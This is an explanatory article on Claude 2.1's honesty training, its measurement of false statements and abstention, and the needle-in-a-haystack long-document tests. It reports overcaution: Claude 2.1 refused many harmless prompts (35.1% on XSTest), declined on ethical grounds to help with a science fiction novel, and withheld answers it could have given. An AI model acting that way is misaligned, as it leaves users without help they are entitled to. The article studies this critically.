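# Claude 2.1's honesty training and its reluctance to answer from long documents

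## What was Claude 2.1, and what did it mean for it to decline a question?

Claude 2.1 is a large language model that the American company Anthropic released on 21 November 2023. People used it through a chat website, claude.ai, or built it into their own software. Anthropic advertised two main improvements over the previous version, Claude 2.0: the new model could take in twice as much text at once, up to about 500 pages, and it made half as many false statements, more often responding that it did not know the answer.

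The two improvements soon seemed to conflict. On the day of the release, a developer published a test in which Claude 2.1 often failed to report a sentence he had planted in a long document. Anthropic responded two weeks later that the model was reluctant to answer from a single sentence that did not fit its surroundings, and that adding one line of text to the start of the model's reply removed most of this reluctance. The episode illustrates a general difficulty in training language models. A model that answers less readily makes fewer mistakes, but it may also withhold correct answers.

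### Tokens and the context window

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude 2.1* (2023), equated 200,000 tokens with roughly 150,000 words, so a token averages about three quarters of an English word. The context window is the most tokens a model can take in for a single request, as Engadget's *Anthropic's ChatGPT rival Claude can now analyze 150,000 words in one prompt* explained. Claude 2.1's limit was 200,000 tokens.

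That window has to hold everything the model works from, including the developer's instructions, any document the user supplies, the question, and the part of the reply already written. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, the technical description of the next generation of models, explains that a Claude model has no access to earlier conversations unless the user pastes them in again. It also explains that the model writes a reply in order, a few characters at a time, predicting each piece from all the text before it, and cannot go back and edit. The opening words of a reply therefore influence everything after them.

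A long context window lets a user put in a whole codebase, a company's financial filings or the *Iliad* and ask questions about it. The window's length was also a selling point. Willison (2023), in *Introducing Claude 2.1*, recalled that Claude's earlier limit of 100,000 tokens, about 300 pages, had been the longest of any major model until OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo with 128,000. Claude 2.1 regained the lead with 200,000, although only paying subscribers could use the full window on claude.ai.

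The doubling was a smaller technical step than it looked. According to Anthropic's *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix*, a two-page supplement to the technical description of Claude 2, the company had trained Claude 2 for a window of 200,000 tokens from the start but sold it with 100,000. The appendix also acknowledges that long windows could be unreliable in the first implementation, and that models sometimes missed information in the middle of a text. Anthropic presented Claude 2.1 as an improvement on this point. The release therefore included the claim that the model could find a fact anywhere in a long document, which outsiders could fairly test.

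### An unchanged base model

Companies build an assistant like Claude in two stages. In pre-training, they train a neural network on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The resulting base model holds most of the facts that the finished assistant will be able to recall, but it does not consistently answer questions or decline them. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. For Claude, this includes training on human feedback, which uses people's judgements to steer the model towards replies they prefer, and Constitutional AI, in which Anthropic writes down principles and trains the model to follow them. Developers can also use post-training to teach a model when to say that it does not know.

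Anthropic wrote in the appendix that Claude 2.1 was "not a new base model", and gave this as its reason for not publishing a full new model card. It added that the model remained similar to Claude 2 in most other respects.

If Claude 2.1 knew about as much as Claude 2.0, the drop in false statements probably came much more from a change in how the model behaved when it didn't know an answer than from learning more facts. Post-training is the likely source of that change. This is an inference, because Anthropic did not publish how Claude 2.1's training differed from Claude 2.0's, and extra training on long documents could also have changed how the model answers.

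Anthropic disclosed a little about the training in December 2023, when it replied to the public test. *Claude fights back against "one weird trick"*, an issue of Mignon Fogarty's newsletter AI Sidequest, quotes the passage. Anthropic wrote that it had trained Claude 2.1 on a mix of data aimed at reducing inaccuracies, and that this included training the model not to answer from a document that holds too little information to justify an answer. The company did not say how much of this data it used, or how heavily the training penalised a wrong answer compared with a missing one.

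### Three aspects of honesty

In Anthropic's documents, "honesty" means more than not lying. The appendix divides it into three aspects, which differ in where the answer should come from.

Anthropic used "hallucination" there to mean treating something as present when it is not. In its example, a user asks for a summary of a document without providing one. A model that hallucinates writes a summary anyway, while an honest model points out that the document is missing.

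Factual accuracy concerns questions the model has to answer from memory. When asked for the fifth most populous city in Bolivia, a model can name the right city, name a wrong one (Anthropic's example is Montero), or reply that it is not sure. Anthropic reported that Claude 2.1 was significantly more likely than Claude 2.0 to reply that it was unsure when it might otherwise have stated something false.

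Faithfulness to long documents means that the model should answer from the text the user has supplied. If someone pastes in a lease and asks how much notice the tenant must give, the model should report the period in that lease, even if most leases have a different one, or say that the lease doesn't specify one. Anthropic was concerned about wrong answers and about models concluding that a document supports a claim when it does not. It described its tests of this faithfulness as still in the early stages of development.

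The announcement used these words more loosely than the appendix. Its heading referred to a halving of "hallucination rates", but the test described under it consisted of factual questions, including the one about the Bolivian city, which measure what the appendix calls factual accuracy. The release's most prominent claim was therefore about recall from memory, while the public test that embarrassed the company was about finding a sentence in a supplied text. A model can do well at one and badly at the other, so the halving of false statements does not show whether the model would have trouble with long documents.

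### Declining for lack of an answer

In all three cases, the best reply sometimes contains no answer, because there is no document, the model does not know the city, or the lease does not mention notice. Replying that it does not know, or that the document does not contain the answer, is called abstention, and a model that does this abstains, or declines. Anthropic still uses the term. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, a far more recent model, Anthropic reported that it abstains less often than Mythos 5 on questions answered from memory, and so gives both more correct and more incorrect answers.

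Anthropic explained the reasoning behind abstention most fully in *The Claude 3 Model Family*, which sorts replies to factual questions into correct, incorrect and unsure. A reply counts as unsure only if the model answers no part of the question, says that it does not know or lacks information, and states nothing that contradicts the reference answer. Ideally, a model would answer every question it knows the answer to and decline the rest. In practice, Anthropic wrote, models that often say they do not know make fewer mistakes but also decline some borderline questions that they would have got right.

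Those answers are lost to over-abstention, which means declining a question that the model could have answered correctly from memory or from the text supplied. To guard against it, Anthropic used a set of about 60 fairly easy questions, such as who created Esperanto and when, to check that its models were not declining too many.

Over-abstention is hard to prove because a tester has to show that the model could have answered the question it declined. Anthropic printed an example in which Claude 2.1 declines a question and the later Claude 3 Opus answers it correctly. That alone does not prove over-abstention, since the newer model may have had knowledge that the older one lacked. Documents make part of the job easier, because a tester who has put the answer into the text knows that the reply "the document does not say" is wrong. But the same reply can result from two different failures. The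 model may have overlooked the sentence, in which case its reply was an honest mistake and training it to answer more readily would only produce guesses. Or it may have picked up the sentence and still declined to answer, in which case the fault lies in its threshold for answering.

### Refusing for fear of harm

Claude 2.1 also declined requests that seemed dangerous or improper, even if it knew enough to answer them. These replies are called harm refusals. Developers want many harm refusals, such as when someone asks for help hurting another person. Others are mistakes, such as when a model refuses to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program.

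Claude 2.1 often refused harmless requests. Anthropic measured this with XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that a model might mistake for unsafe ones. Claude 2.1 refused 35.1% of roughly two hundred prompts, compared with 9% for Claude 3 Opus. In response to feedback from customers and users, Anthropic also collected harmless requests that Claude 2.1 tended to refuse. In one published comparison, Claude 2.1 declines on ethical grounds to help with a science fiction novel, while Claude 3 Opus responds to the same prompt with an outline. In the Claude 3 release text, as carried by AIwire (2024), Anthropic acknowledged that earlier Claude models often refused unnecessarily and attributed this to a lack of contextual understanding.

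People at the time, including Anthropic, used the word "refusal" for both behaviours, which causes confusion. One part of *The Claude 3 Model Family* uses it for declining requests that a model wrongly classes as unsafe. A later part, on finding a planted sentence in a long document, uses it for replies that give no answer, although nothing in that test is dangerous. In the press, The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context "prompt hack" shows the weirdness of LLMs* likewise describes Claude 2.1 as having "refused" when the model was reluctant to rely on one out-of-place sentence.

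Harm refusals and abstentions need to be explained and repaired separately, although a user who met both could reasonably conclude that Claude 2.1 was just unhelpful. A harm refusal depends on how the model classifies the request, while an abstention depends on whether it has enough information to answer. The fall from 35.1% to 9% is good evidence that Anthropic reduced mistaken harm refusals between the two generations, but it provides no evidence about whether the newer models had become more willing to answer from a long document.

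### From the release to Claude 3

Greg Kamradt, the developer behind the public test, had already run it on GPT-4 Turbo. In this needle-in-a-haystack test, the tester plants one sentence (the needle) in a long unrelated text (the haystack) and asks a question that the sentence answers. Kamradt used essays by the investor Paul Graham as the haystack. In his post about Claude 2.1, dated 21 November 2023, the day of the release, and reproduced by DailyAI, he wrote that Anthropic had approached him with early access to the model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's best Claude 2.1 feature suffers the same fate as GPT-4 Turbo* reported that Claude 2.1's performance dropped sharply above about 90,000 tokens, less than half of the advertised window.

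Anthropic published its reply on 6 December 2023. *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* (Willison, 2023) noted the main result the same day, which was that one added sentence had raised the model's score from 27% to 98% on Anthropic's own evaluation. Fogarty, who thought Kamradt's test had tarnished the launch, told her readers she now felt better about recommending the larger window, and remarked that this was of course what Anthropic wanted people to conclude.

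In March 2024 Anthropic released the Claude 3 models, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, in ascending order of capability. Anthropic also published comparisons between these models and Claude 2.1 on harm-related refusals, factual questions answered from memory, and finding a planted sentence in a long document.

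## How did Anthropic measure the halving of false statements, and what does the measure show?

Anthropic tested both models on 150 factual questions it had compiled, and Claude 2.1 gave about half as many false answers as Claude 2.0. The measure counts only false answers, so it does not show whether Claude 2.1 also gave fewer correct ones.

### A list of 150 questions

In the Claude 2.1 appendix, Anthropic described the questions as open-ended, covering diverse topics and varying widely in difficulty. The model had to produce its own answer to an open-ended question instead of picking one from a list, so a blind guess would rarely be right. Anthropic considered many of the questions so hard or specific that it did not expect a plain language model to answer them correctly.

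That difficulty is the reason for the unusual grading. If Anthropic had counted only correct answers, a model that named the wrong Bolivian city and a model that admitted it was not sure would both have scored zero. Anthropic's rubric instead counted each model's correct, incorrect and uncertain answers separately. The "false statements" in the announcement are the incorrect answers, which do not include admissions of uncertainty.

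Anthropic wrote in the announcement that it had chosen the questions to probe known weaknesses in current models, so they were not a sample of what people ask Claude. Such questions give a model many chances to guess, so training against guessing can show a large effect. Someone who mostly asked easy questions would already have seen few false statements and might hardly have noticed the change. Anthropic also used the questions to guide its internal work on accuracy. A test that developers consult while building a model is a weaker check than one they see only at the end, even if they never train on the questions, because they tend to keep whatever raises the score.

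Outsiders could not repeat the test because Anthropic did not publish the questions. It also did not say whether people or a language model had graded the replies, give error bars, or explain how it graded a reply such as "I'm not certain, but I think it is Montero". The strict definition of an unsure reply, under which the model must answer no part of the question, came with Claude 3. If the graders in 2023 counted hedged guesses as uncertain, part of the improvement could have come from the model making the same wrong guesses in more careful wording. There is no evidence that this happened, but the published rubric doesn't rule it out.

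The missing error bars matter because 150 questions is a small sample. Suppose, for illustration, that Claude 2.0 got 60 of the questions wrong and Claude 2.1 got 30 wrong. If we treat the two results as independent samples from a larger stock of similar questions, the usual 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 27% to about 66%. The real interval would probably be narrower, because both models answered the same questions. A reduction of this size is very unlikely to be an accident, but "half" is a rough figure. A small loss of correct answers would have been much harder to detect. A fall from 40% to 35% correct is a difference of seven or eight questions out of 150, which chance could easily produce.

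### Several ways to halve the errors

Anthropic plotted the scores but did not state, in the text of either the appendix or the announcement, what share of the questions either model answered correctly. Going by the wording of the claim alone, that share could have risen, stayed the same or fallen.

Take an old model that answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, answers 40 wrongly and says that it is unsure about 20. Here are three new models, each of which makes half as many false statements:

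| Invented results for 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Unsure | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Selective model: withholds only wrong answers | 40 | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| Cautious model: withholds some right answers too | 25 | 20 | 55 | 44% |
| Random model: withholds every other answer | 20 | 20 | 60 | 50% |

The selective model withholds 20 wrong answers and no others, so its users are better off, or at least no worse off. The cautious model withholds 35 answers, of which 20 were wrong and 15 were right, and those 15 are over-abstention. The random model withholds half its answers regardless of whether they are wrong. This halves its false statements, but each answer it still gives is exactly as likely to be wrong as an answer from the old model.

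"Half as many false statements" would mean that an answer from Claude 2.1 was half as likely to be wrong only if the model gave as many answers as its predecessor, with a correct answer replacing each false one. The old model would have to move to 60 correct, 20 wrong and 20 unsure, and none of the three models has those results. That change would be a gain in knowledge, but Anthropic described a gain in willingness to "demur".

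The Decoder's *Anthropic releases its latest LLM Claude 2.1 as OpenAI self-destructs* reports that the new model discarded nearly twice as many answers as its predecessor when it was uncertain. The article does not give a source for the figure, which probably comes from Anthropic's plot. Even if accurate, the figure only narrows the possibilities, because the change in correct answers also depends on the old model's shares of correct, wrong and unsure replies. Suppose that wrong answers halve and unsure replies exactly double. The number of correct answers then changes by half of the old wrong answers minus all of the old unsure replies. For the old model in the table, that is 20 minus 20, so the number of correct answers stays the same, as in the selective model. A model that started from 30 correct, 40 wrong and 30 unsure would end at 20 correct, 20 wrong and 60 unsure, losing a third of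 its correct answers. One that started from 50 correct, 40 wrong and 10 unsure would end at 60, 20 and 20, a gain of 10 correct answers.

Nunwick (2023), in *Anthropic releases new chatbot updates to rival OpenAI*, went further than the evidence in reporting that Claude 2.1 was "now twice as honest, with a 30% reduction of hallucinations". The 30% figure comes from a separate claim about answers drawn from documents, and the random model would also qualify as "twice as honest".

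### When declining pays

Whether the cautious model improves on the old one depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as a scoring rule in which a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is at least 0 and less than 1.

Let p be the model's confidence, the probability that its best answer is right. If it answers, it earns 1 point with probability p and loses t/(1 − t) points with probability 1 − p. The expected score is

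p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Declining always scores 0, so answering is better only when this expression is greater than 0. Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Expanding both sides and cancelling pt leaves p > t. The model should therefore answer when its confidence is above the threshold t and decline when it is below.

At t = 0.5, a wrong answer costs 0.5/0.5 = 1 point. A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points from answering and should answer. At 40% it can expect −0.2 and should decline. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The model that is 60% sure now expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should keep quiet about the very question it was right to answer under the milder rule. It would need to be more than 75% sure. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which is a slip, since a penalty of 2 corresponds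 to a threshold of two thirds.)

Applied to the invented models, the rule gives these totals:

| Total score on 100 questions | Wrong answer costs 0 | Wrong answer costs 1 (t = 0.5) | Wrong answer costs 3 (t = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 0 | −80 |
| Selective model | 40 | 20 | −20 |
| Cautious model | 25 | 5 | −35 |
| Random model | 20 | 0 | −40 |
| A model that always declines | 0 | 0 | 0 |

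The cautious model scores worse than the old model when errors carry no penalty and better when each one loses 1 point or more. Of the 35 answers it withheld, 15 (43%) were right, so withholding them helps anyone whose threshold is above 43% and hurts anyone whose threshold is below it. A pub quiz player would want the old model, but a pharmacist checking a dose would not. By the scoring in the last column, the pharmacist should prefer a model that never answers over any of the four.

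Counting only false statements is the extreme case of this scoring. It gives no credit for correct answers, which amounts to moving t towards 1, where the penalty for an error grows without limit. A model that declined every question would get the best possible score. Anthropic plainly did not build such a model, and it counted correct answers in its own evaluation. But the figure it announced does not show whether the model became better at telling which of its answers would be wrong or just declined more questions.

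A developer sets the threshold, deliberately or not, by how strongly training penalises wrong answers relative to missing ones. The model need not calculate anything, as long as it learns to decline in the kinds of cases where answering tended to score worse than declining. Anthropic did not disclose how it balanced these penalties, so nobody outside the company knows what threshold Claude 2.1's training aimed at.

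The rule also assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 60% confidence are right about 60% of the time. Kalai and colleagues reprint an OpenAI chart in which the pre-trained GPT-4 is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and they note that post-training may make a model less calibrated. If it does, the model can decline questions it would reliably get right, even if the developer picked a sensible threshold.

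A perfectly calibrated model would also lose some correct answers by withholding those it is unsure of. Four in ten of the answers it holds with 40% confidence are right, and with a threshold of 50% it withholds all of them. To avoid any loss, as the selective model does, a model would have to give its wrong answers lower confidence than all of its right ones. Raising the threshold with the same knowledge therefore normally loses some correct answers, and researchers have since measured how many in training experiments. Anthropic could hope to improve the model's sense of what it knows while raising the threshold. The halving is consistent with either change or with both.

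### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models in 2023 were cruder than Anthropic's. They gave 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, which is the scoring rule with t = 0. Under that rule an answer earns p points on average and a declined question earns none, so a model gets the best score by always answering, however little it knows. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that does not know someone's birthday. A guess of 10 September has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" always scores zero, so over thousands of questions a model that guesses will score higher than one that admits it doesn't know.

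Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech use this to explain why language models still make confident false statements after years of effort to stop them. Their account begins with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text and picks up regular patterns, such as spelling, very reliably. Some facts follow no pattern, and if such a fact is rare in the training text, the model has little to go on except what a plausible answer looks like. They prove a lower bound for an idealised version of this situation: if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a calibrated base model should be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if the training text contains no errors.

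Post-training could correct this, but the paper argues that common tests discourage developers from teaching a model to decline. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examined, nine, including tests of mathematics, programming and scientific knowledge, graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies on a scale from 1 to 10, and an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair reply that contains a hallucination. A developer who trains a model to admit ignorance more often can therefore expect it to drop in the rankings.

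Results for two OpenAI models show how misleading the usual score, the share of correct answers, can be. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI reported that o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer GPT-5-mini, run with reasoning, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. GPT-5-mini was therefore only two points behind on correct answers, but its share of wrong answers was 49 points lower. When the models did answer, o4-mini was wrong 76% of the time and GPT-5-mini was still wrong 54% of the time. It takes all three shares to see this. They also suggest that a large drop in false statements need not mean many fewer correct answers, although these are two different models, and GPT-5-mini may have known different things.

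Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) showed why correct and wrong answers need separate counts in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their work published in *Nature*. They had each of four leading models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) answer every SimpleQA question twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the model gave the first answer, and if not, it declined. This reduced both wrong and correct answers for all four models. Anyone comparing the models with and without this check by accuracy alone would therefore have rejected it.

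Anthropic's three-way grading in 2023 avoided the fault that Kalai and colleagues criticise, and in that respect it was ahead of common practice. But the announcement reported the drop in false statements without reporting accuracy. Readers need both figures to tell whether the model made fewer false statements and whether it also gave fewer correct answers.

One way to combine the counts is a "net score", in which a correct answer adds 1 and a wrong answer subtracts 1. This sets the threshold for answering at 50% confidence, which Kalai and colleagues consider arguably better than a threshold of zero but not right for every purpose, since a made-up expansion of an acronym does little damage compared with a made-up weight limit for a lift. They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. A model that adjusts to the stated penalty can guess in a quiz and hold back on a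 safety question, whereas a model with one unstated threshold will answer too readily for some users and decline too often for others. The announcement and the appendix do not indicate that Claude 2.1 received any such instruction in the 150-question test.

Kalai and colleagues also concede that three grades are too few, though they defend them as an improvement on two. Naming the sixth largest city and naming a city in another country both count as "wrong", and a model can express doubt in many ways other than refusing to answer, such as leaving out a dubious detail or asking what the user means.

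Anthropic's reporting has since become fuller. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described the changes in all three kinds of reply together and added a net accuracy score, which was slightly below that of Mythos 5 but within the error bars. This lets readers see that the newer model gives more of one kind of reply and less of another, with about the same net accuracy.

### The claims about documents

Anthropic also claimed that, when answering from a supplied text, Claude 2.1 gave 30% fewer incorrect answers than Claude 2.0 and was three to four times less likely to mistakenly conclude that a document supported a particular claim. In the announcement, Anthropic connected these results with long, complex documents that demand high accuracy, such as legal documents, financial reports and technical specifications, though it said it was still developing the tests.

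Neither document describes the test behind the 30% figure or the one behind the three-to-four-fold reduction. Neither specifies how many texts Anthropic used, how long they were or what questions it asked about them. The appendix includes a chart of results on HotpotQA, a public set of factual questions, but doesn't state whether either figure comes from it.

For the HotpotQA test, Anthropic gave the model each question with a fixed set of excerpts from Wikipedia. It first tried to remove the questions that Claude could answer from prior knowledge. A model that already knows where an author was born can answer correctly without reading the excerpt, so the filter makes a correct answer better evidence that the model used the text. The appendix describes the excerpts as "snippets" and does not state their total length, so the chart does not show how the model performed with 200,000 tokens of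 text.

The 30% drop in incorrect answers has the same weakness as the halving. A model can give fewer incorrect answers about a document because it understands the document better, or because it more often replies that the answer isn't there. Distinguishing the two would require the shares of correct answers and declined questions, and the text gives neither.

The claim about support is easier to misread, because it sounds like a measure of comprehension. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tester shows a model 100 claims that a contract does not support, and the model wrongly accepts 20 of them. A fourfold reduction would bring that down to 5. The tester also shows it 100 claims that the contract does support. A model that has learned to read more carefully will accept about as many of these as before, or more, but one that has only become harder to convince will reject some of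 them and tell the user that the contract lacks a provision it actually contains. Anthropic reported how often its models wrongly accepted unsupported claims, but gave no figure for how often they wrongly rejected supported ones.

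## What did the needle-in-a-haystack test of Claude 2.1 do and find?

Greg Kamradt ran his needle-in-a-haystack test on Claude 2.1 with texts of 35 different lengths, placing the needle at 35 depths in each, from top to bottom. The model reliably found the needle when the text was short, or when the needle was at the very top or bottom. It began to miss the needle in texts of about 24,000 tokens and did far worse beyond about 90,000. Users therefore could not count on Claude 2.1 to report a stray sentence from a long document. The test is weaker evidence about other kinds of facts, because every trial used the same needle and the same question.

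### The procedure

Kamradt (2023) dates the GPT-4 run to 8 November and the Claude run to 21 November in *Needle In A Haystack*, the notes to his published code. The procedure was much the same both times. He cut Paul Graham's essays to a chosen length and inserted the needle at a chosen depth. The needle was a statement that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day, which has little to do with the essays. He then asked the model for the most fun thing to do in San Francisco and told it not to give information from outside the document.

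GPT-4 graded each reply by comparing it with the needle. Inspect Evals' *Needle in a Haystack (NIAH)*, a later version of the test in a collection maintained by the UK AI Security Institute, reprints the scale from Kamradt's code. A reply scores 10 if it is completely accurate, 7 if it has minor omissions, 5 if it is moderately relevant but inaccurate, 3 if it has minor relevance, and 1 if it is completely unrelated.

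Kamradt's slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, list the context lengths and depths he tried on Claude 2.1. The lengths run from 1,000 to 200,000 tokens in steps of about 6,000, and the depths run from 0% to 100%. Combining every length with every depth gives a grid of 1,225 cells.

Kamradt almost certainly ran one trial for each combination of length and depth, or 1,225 in all, though press accounts left the number unclear. The Decoder wrote of 35 queries, but 35 is the number of lengths and also the number of depths. *Anthropic Claude 2.1 LLM turbocharges performance, offers beta tool use* put the cost at about $1,000, towards which Anthropic had offered credits. The texts averaged about 100,000 tokens, so 1,225 trials would have used about 123 million tokens and cost about $980 at Claude 2.1's price of $8 per million input tokens. Thirty-five trials would have cost about $28, and two trials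 per combination nearly $2,000.

### Where Claude 2.1 missed the needle

The Decoder reported that accuracy was almost 100% at the beginning and end of the document, and that losses started at about 24,000 tokens. Kamradt himself wrote that recall at the bottom of the document grew "increasingly worse" from about 90,000 tokens. The developer Nils Durner, whose blog post *Claude 2.1* appeared soon after the release, passed on a reader's remark that recall at the bottom was "basically 0%".

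These descriptions of the bottom probably refer to different placements, which would explain why they seem to contradict each other. At a depth of 100%, the needle is the last sentence of the text. The next placement up is 99.1%, which in a text of 200,000 tokens leaves 1,800 tokens, or roughly 1,350 words, after the needle. A model could reliably report the final sentence and still miss one a few pages earlier.

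The overall score supports this reading, if it comes from this run. *The Needle In a Haystack Test* (Dhinakaran and Jolley, 2024) gives Claude 2.1's score on Kamradt's test as 27%. Twenty of the 35 depths were in the top or bottom tenth of the document, so near-perfect recall throughout those two tenths would have produced an average of at least 57%. The reliable zone must have been much thinner, at least in the longer texts. But the origin of the 27% is uncertain, because Willison attributed the same figure to Anthropic's own evaluation and Kamradt's slides show no average.

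Kamradt advised developers that the wording of a prompt matters, that they should not assume a model will retrieve a fact, and that shorter inputs give better results.

### The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo

GPT-4 Turbo had also lost the needle in long texts, though much less often.

| Kamradt's two tests | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lengths | 15, from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens | 35, from 1,000 to 200,000 tokens |
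| Depths | 15 | 35, bunched towards the two ends |
| Cells in the grid | 225 | 1,225 |
| Trials per cell | Two at the larger lengths | Almost certainly one |
| First losses | Above about 73,000 tokens | At about 24,000 tokens |

On the GPT-4 chart, 27 of the 225 cells show less than 100%, and seven of those show 0%. These lower scores came from long texts with the needle between 10% and 50% of the way down. Dhinakaran and Jolley described a similar pattern for Claude 2.1, whose recall generally improved as the needle moved down the document. Both models found the needle when it was the first sentence.

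Durner noted that the two models count tokens differently. He ran the text of a European Union regulation through both companies' tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, and Anthropic's produced about 12% more tokens for the English version and 18% more for the Italian. He called this a quick calculation that he had not double-checked. If the English ratio holds for Graham's essays, and if Kamradt measured each text in the tested model's own tokens, then GPT-4 Turbo's 73,000 tokens equal about 82,000 of Claude's. That is close to the 90,000 at which Claude 2.1's recall fell sharply. The models differed more below and above that length, where Claude 2.1 missed scattered needles even in much shorter texts and far more than GPT-4 Turbo in long ones.

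### One trial per cell

The repeated trials on GPT-4 Turbo give some idea of how much chance affects a single cell. The grading scale allows only the marks 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10. Two trials can average 55% only if one earns a 10 and the other a 1, and they can average 65% only if one earns a 10 and the other a 3. Kamradt's chart has six cells at 55% and eleven at 65%. In those 17 cells, GPT-4 Turbo most likely reported the needle once and missed it once, at the same length and the same depth. (The cells at 0% do not fit a scale that starts at 1, so he must have converted some marks in another way.)

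If Claude 2.1 was similarly erratic, a single failure or success on its chart means little. Results over larger areas of the chart are more reliable. Each length has 35 trials, so a measured recall of 50% at one length has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, assuming the trials are independent. Sampling error doesn't explain a decline that continues over hundreds of cells.

More trials of the same kind would have measured more precisely how Claude 2.1 handles one sentence about a sandwich, but they would not have shown whether the result holds for other needles.

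### Crowded depths

Kamradt spaced the depths along a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, so that they were close together near 0% and 100% and farther apart in between. This spacing gives more detail at the two ends, where earlier tests had shown recall changing quickly, but only seven of the 35 depths fall in the middle half of the document.

The uneven spacing doesn't distort the chart, but it does distort an average. A model that always found a needle in the top or bottom tenth of a text, and never found one elsewhere, would score about 20% with evenly spaced needles but 20 out of 35, or 57%, on Kamradt's depths. The spacing can also lower an average. A model that failed only within the last tenth, and not at the final sentence, would fail nine of 35 trials on these depths but only about one in ten with even spacing. Claude 2.1 had trouble both in the middle and towards the bottom, so it isn't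 clear whether the spacing raised or lowered its average.

The same kind of imbalance spoiled a later experiment. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model found all the needles 25% of the time when there were four and 85% of the time when there were eight, though adding needles should not make the task easier. The program had put more of the eight needles near the end of the text, so the test was measuring placement. The experimenters threw the result out and fixed the positions.

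### What the grader could not record

The grading scale has no mark for a declined answer. If Claude 2.1 replied that the essays did not mention the subject, GPT-4 could only class the reply as unrelated or barely relevant, as it would a reply recommending the Golden Gate Bridge. Treating the two alike is fair for some purposes, since both fail to retrieve the needle, but the chart does not show whether Claude 2.1 declined to answer or made a false statement.

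Kamradt also ran no trials without a needle, so a model that guessed freely lost no points for inventing an answer when the document contained none. The test therefore favored models that were willing to answer, much as Anthropic's count of false statements favored models that were reluctant to.

Automated graders make mistakes. Owen Parsons, who contributed the Inspect Evals version, checked the grades that one Mistral model had given its own replies and found many correct answers marked wrong because their content seemed fictional. One needle was about a band performing on the Moon, and the grader marked the answer wrong because no band had done so. For most needle positions, the grader labelled between 10% and 20% of the replies "unrelated", though some of those replies had in fact missed the needle. Parsons also found that nearly all the grades were either 10 or 1, so the five-step scale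 worked in practice as a pass or fail.

Kamradt used a stronger model as the grader and a less fanciful needle, so errors on this scale seem unlikely in his test. Durner still counted the lack of human grading as one of the test's weaknesses. He also objected that the needle was irrelevant to the essays, and that a model's ignoring such noise would be an advantage for many uses.

### Anthropic's own recall chart

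Anthropic had also measured recall. The Claude 2.1 appendix promises better use of the full context window, "without making mistakes", and supports this with a chart of recall at different lengths. It says the purpose was to test recall from all sections of a long text.

The appendix does not describe the documents, the questions, the number of trials or how Anthropic scored the answers. Customers therefore could not tell whether the chart covered the case Kamradt tested, in which a single sentence is unrelated to the rest of the document. Both results could be correct, since a model might do well on questions about a report's main content and badly on a sentence that someone has inserted into it. But Kamradt's test contradicts "without making mistakes" as a general description of the model. His procedure was also public, so other people could repeat it and change one part at a time.

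### Other needles

The most direct replication came from Arize, a company that makes software for testing language models. Dhinakaran, one of its founders, and Jolley replaced the sentence about the sandwich with one containing a random number. *Evaluating Multilingual Long-Context Models for Retrieval and Reasoning* (2024), which borrowed the design, gives the needle as "The special magic {city} number is: {number}". The city and number changed from trial to trial. According to Arize's *Enhancements in Random Number Quiz for Improved Evals Performance*, the number had seven digits, and a program searched the reply for that exact string.

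These changes remove several of the doubts about Kamradt's design. The model cannot guess a seven-digit number or know it from training, the result no longer depends on one sentence, and no grader has to interpret the reply. Dhinakaran and Jolley tested Claude 2.1 with Kamradt's prompt and with the revised one Anthropic had published in December. With Kamradt's prompt they got a chart similar to his, with most failures in long texts where the needle was near the beginning. With the revised prompt they got 74 misses instead of 165, but could not reproduce Anthropic's 98%.

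Their article does not give the total number of trials, which makes the misses hard to interpret. On a grid of 15 by 15, 165 misses would mean a recall of 27%, and 74 would mean 67%. On a grid of 35 by 35, the same counts would mean 87% and 94%. The misses fell by 55% regardless of the total, and the similar chart is good evidence that Claude 2.1's trouble was not limited to the sentence about sandwiches in San Francisco. But the magic number was also out of place in an essay by Paul Graham, so the replication does not show how the model handled facts that fit their surroundings. Dhinakaran and Jolley also tested whether the models recognised that no answer was present, but their article gives no figures for that test.

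The choice of needle can change a score a great deal. *LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent* (Machlab and Battle, 2024) showed this with nine other models, comparing three needles in a haystack of Graham's essays. GPT-4 Turbo scored 68.2% on Kamradt's sentence, 93.7% on a version with invented places instead of San Francisco and Dolores Park, and 100% on a sentence about a made-up company receiving a patent. The scale ran from 1 to 5, so a complete failure still scored 20%. If every reply scored either 1 or 5, a score of 68.2% means that the model reported the needle in about 60% of trials.

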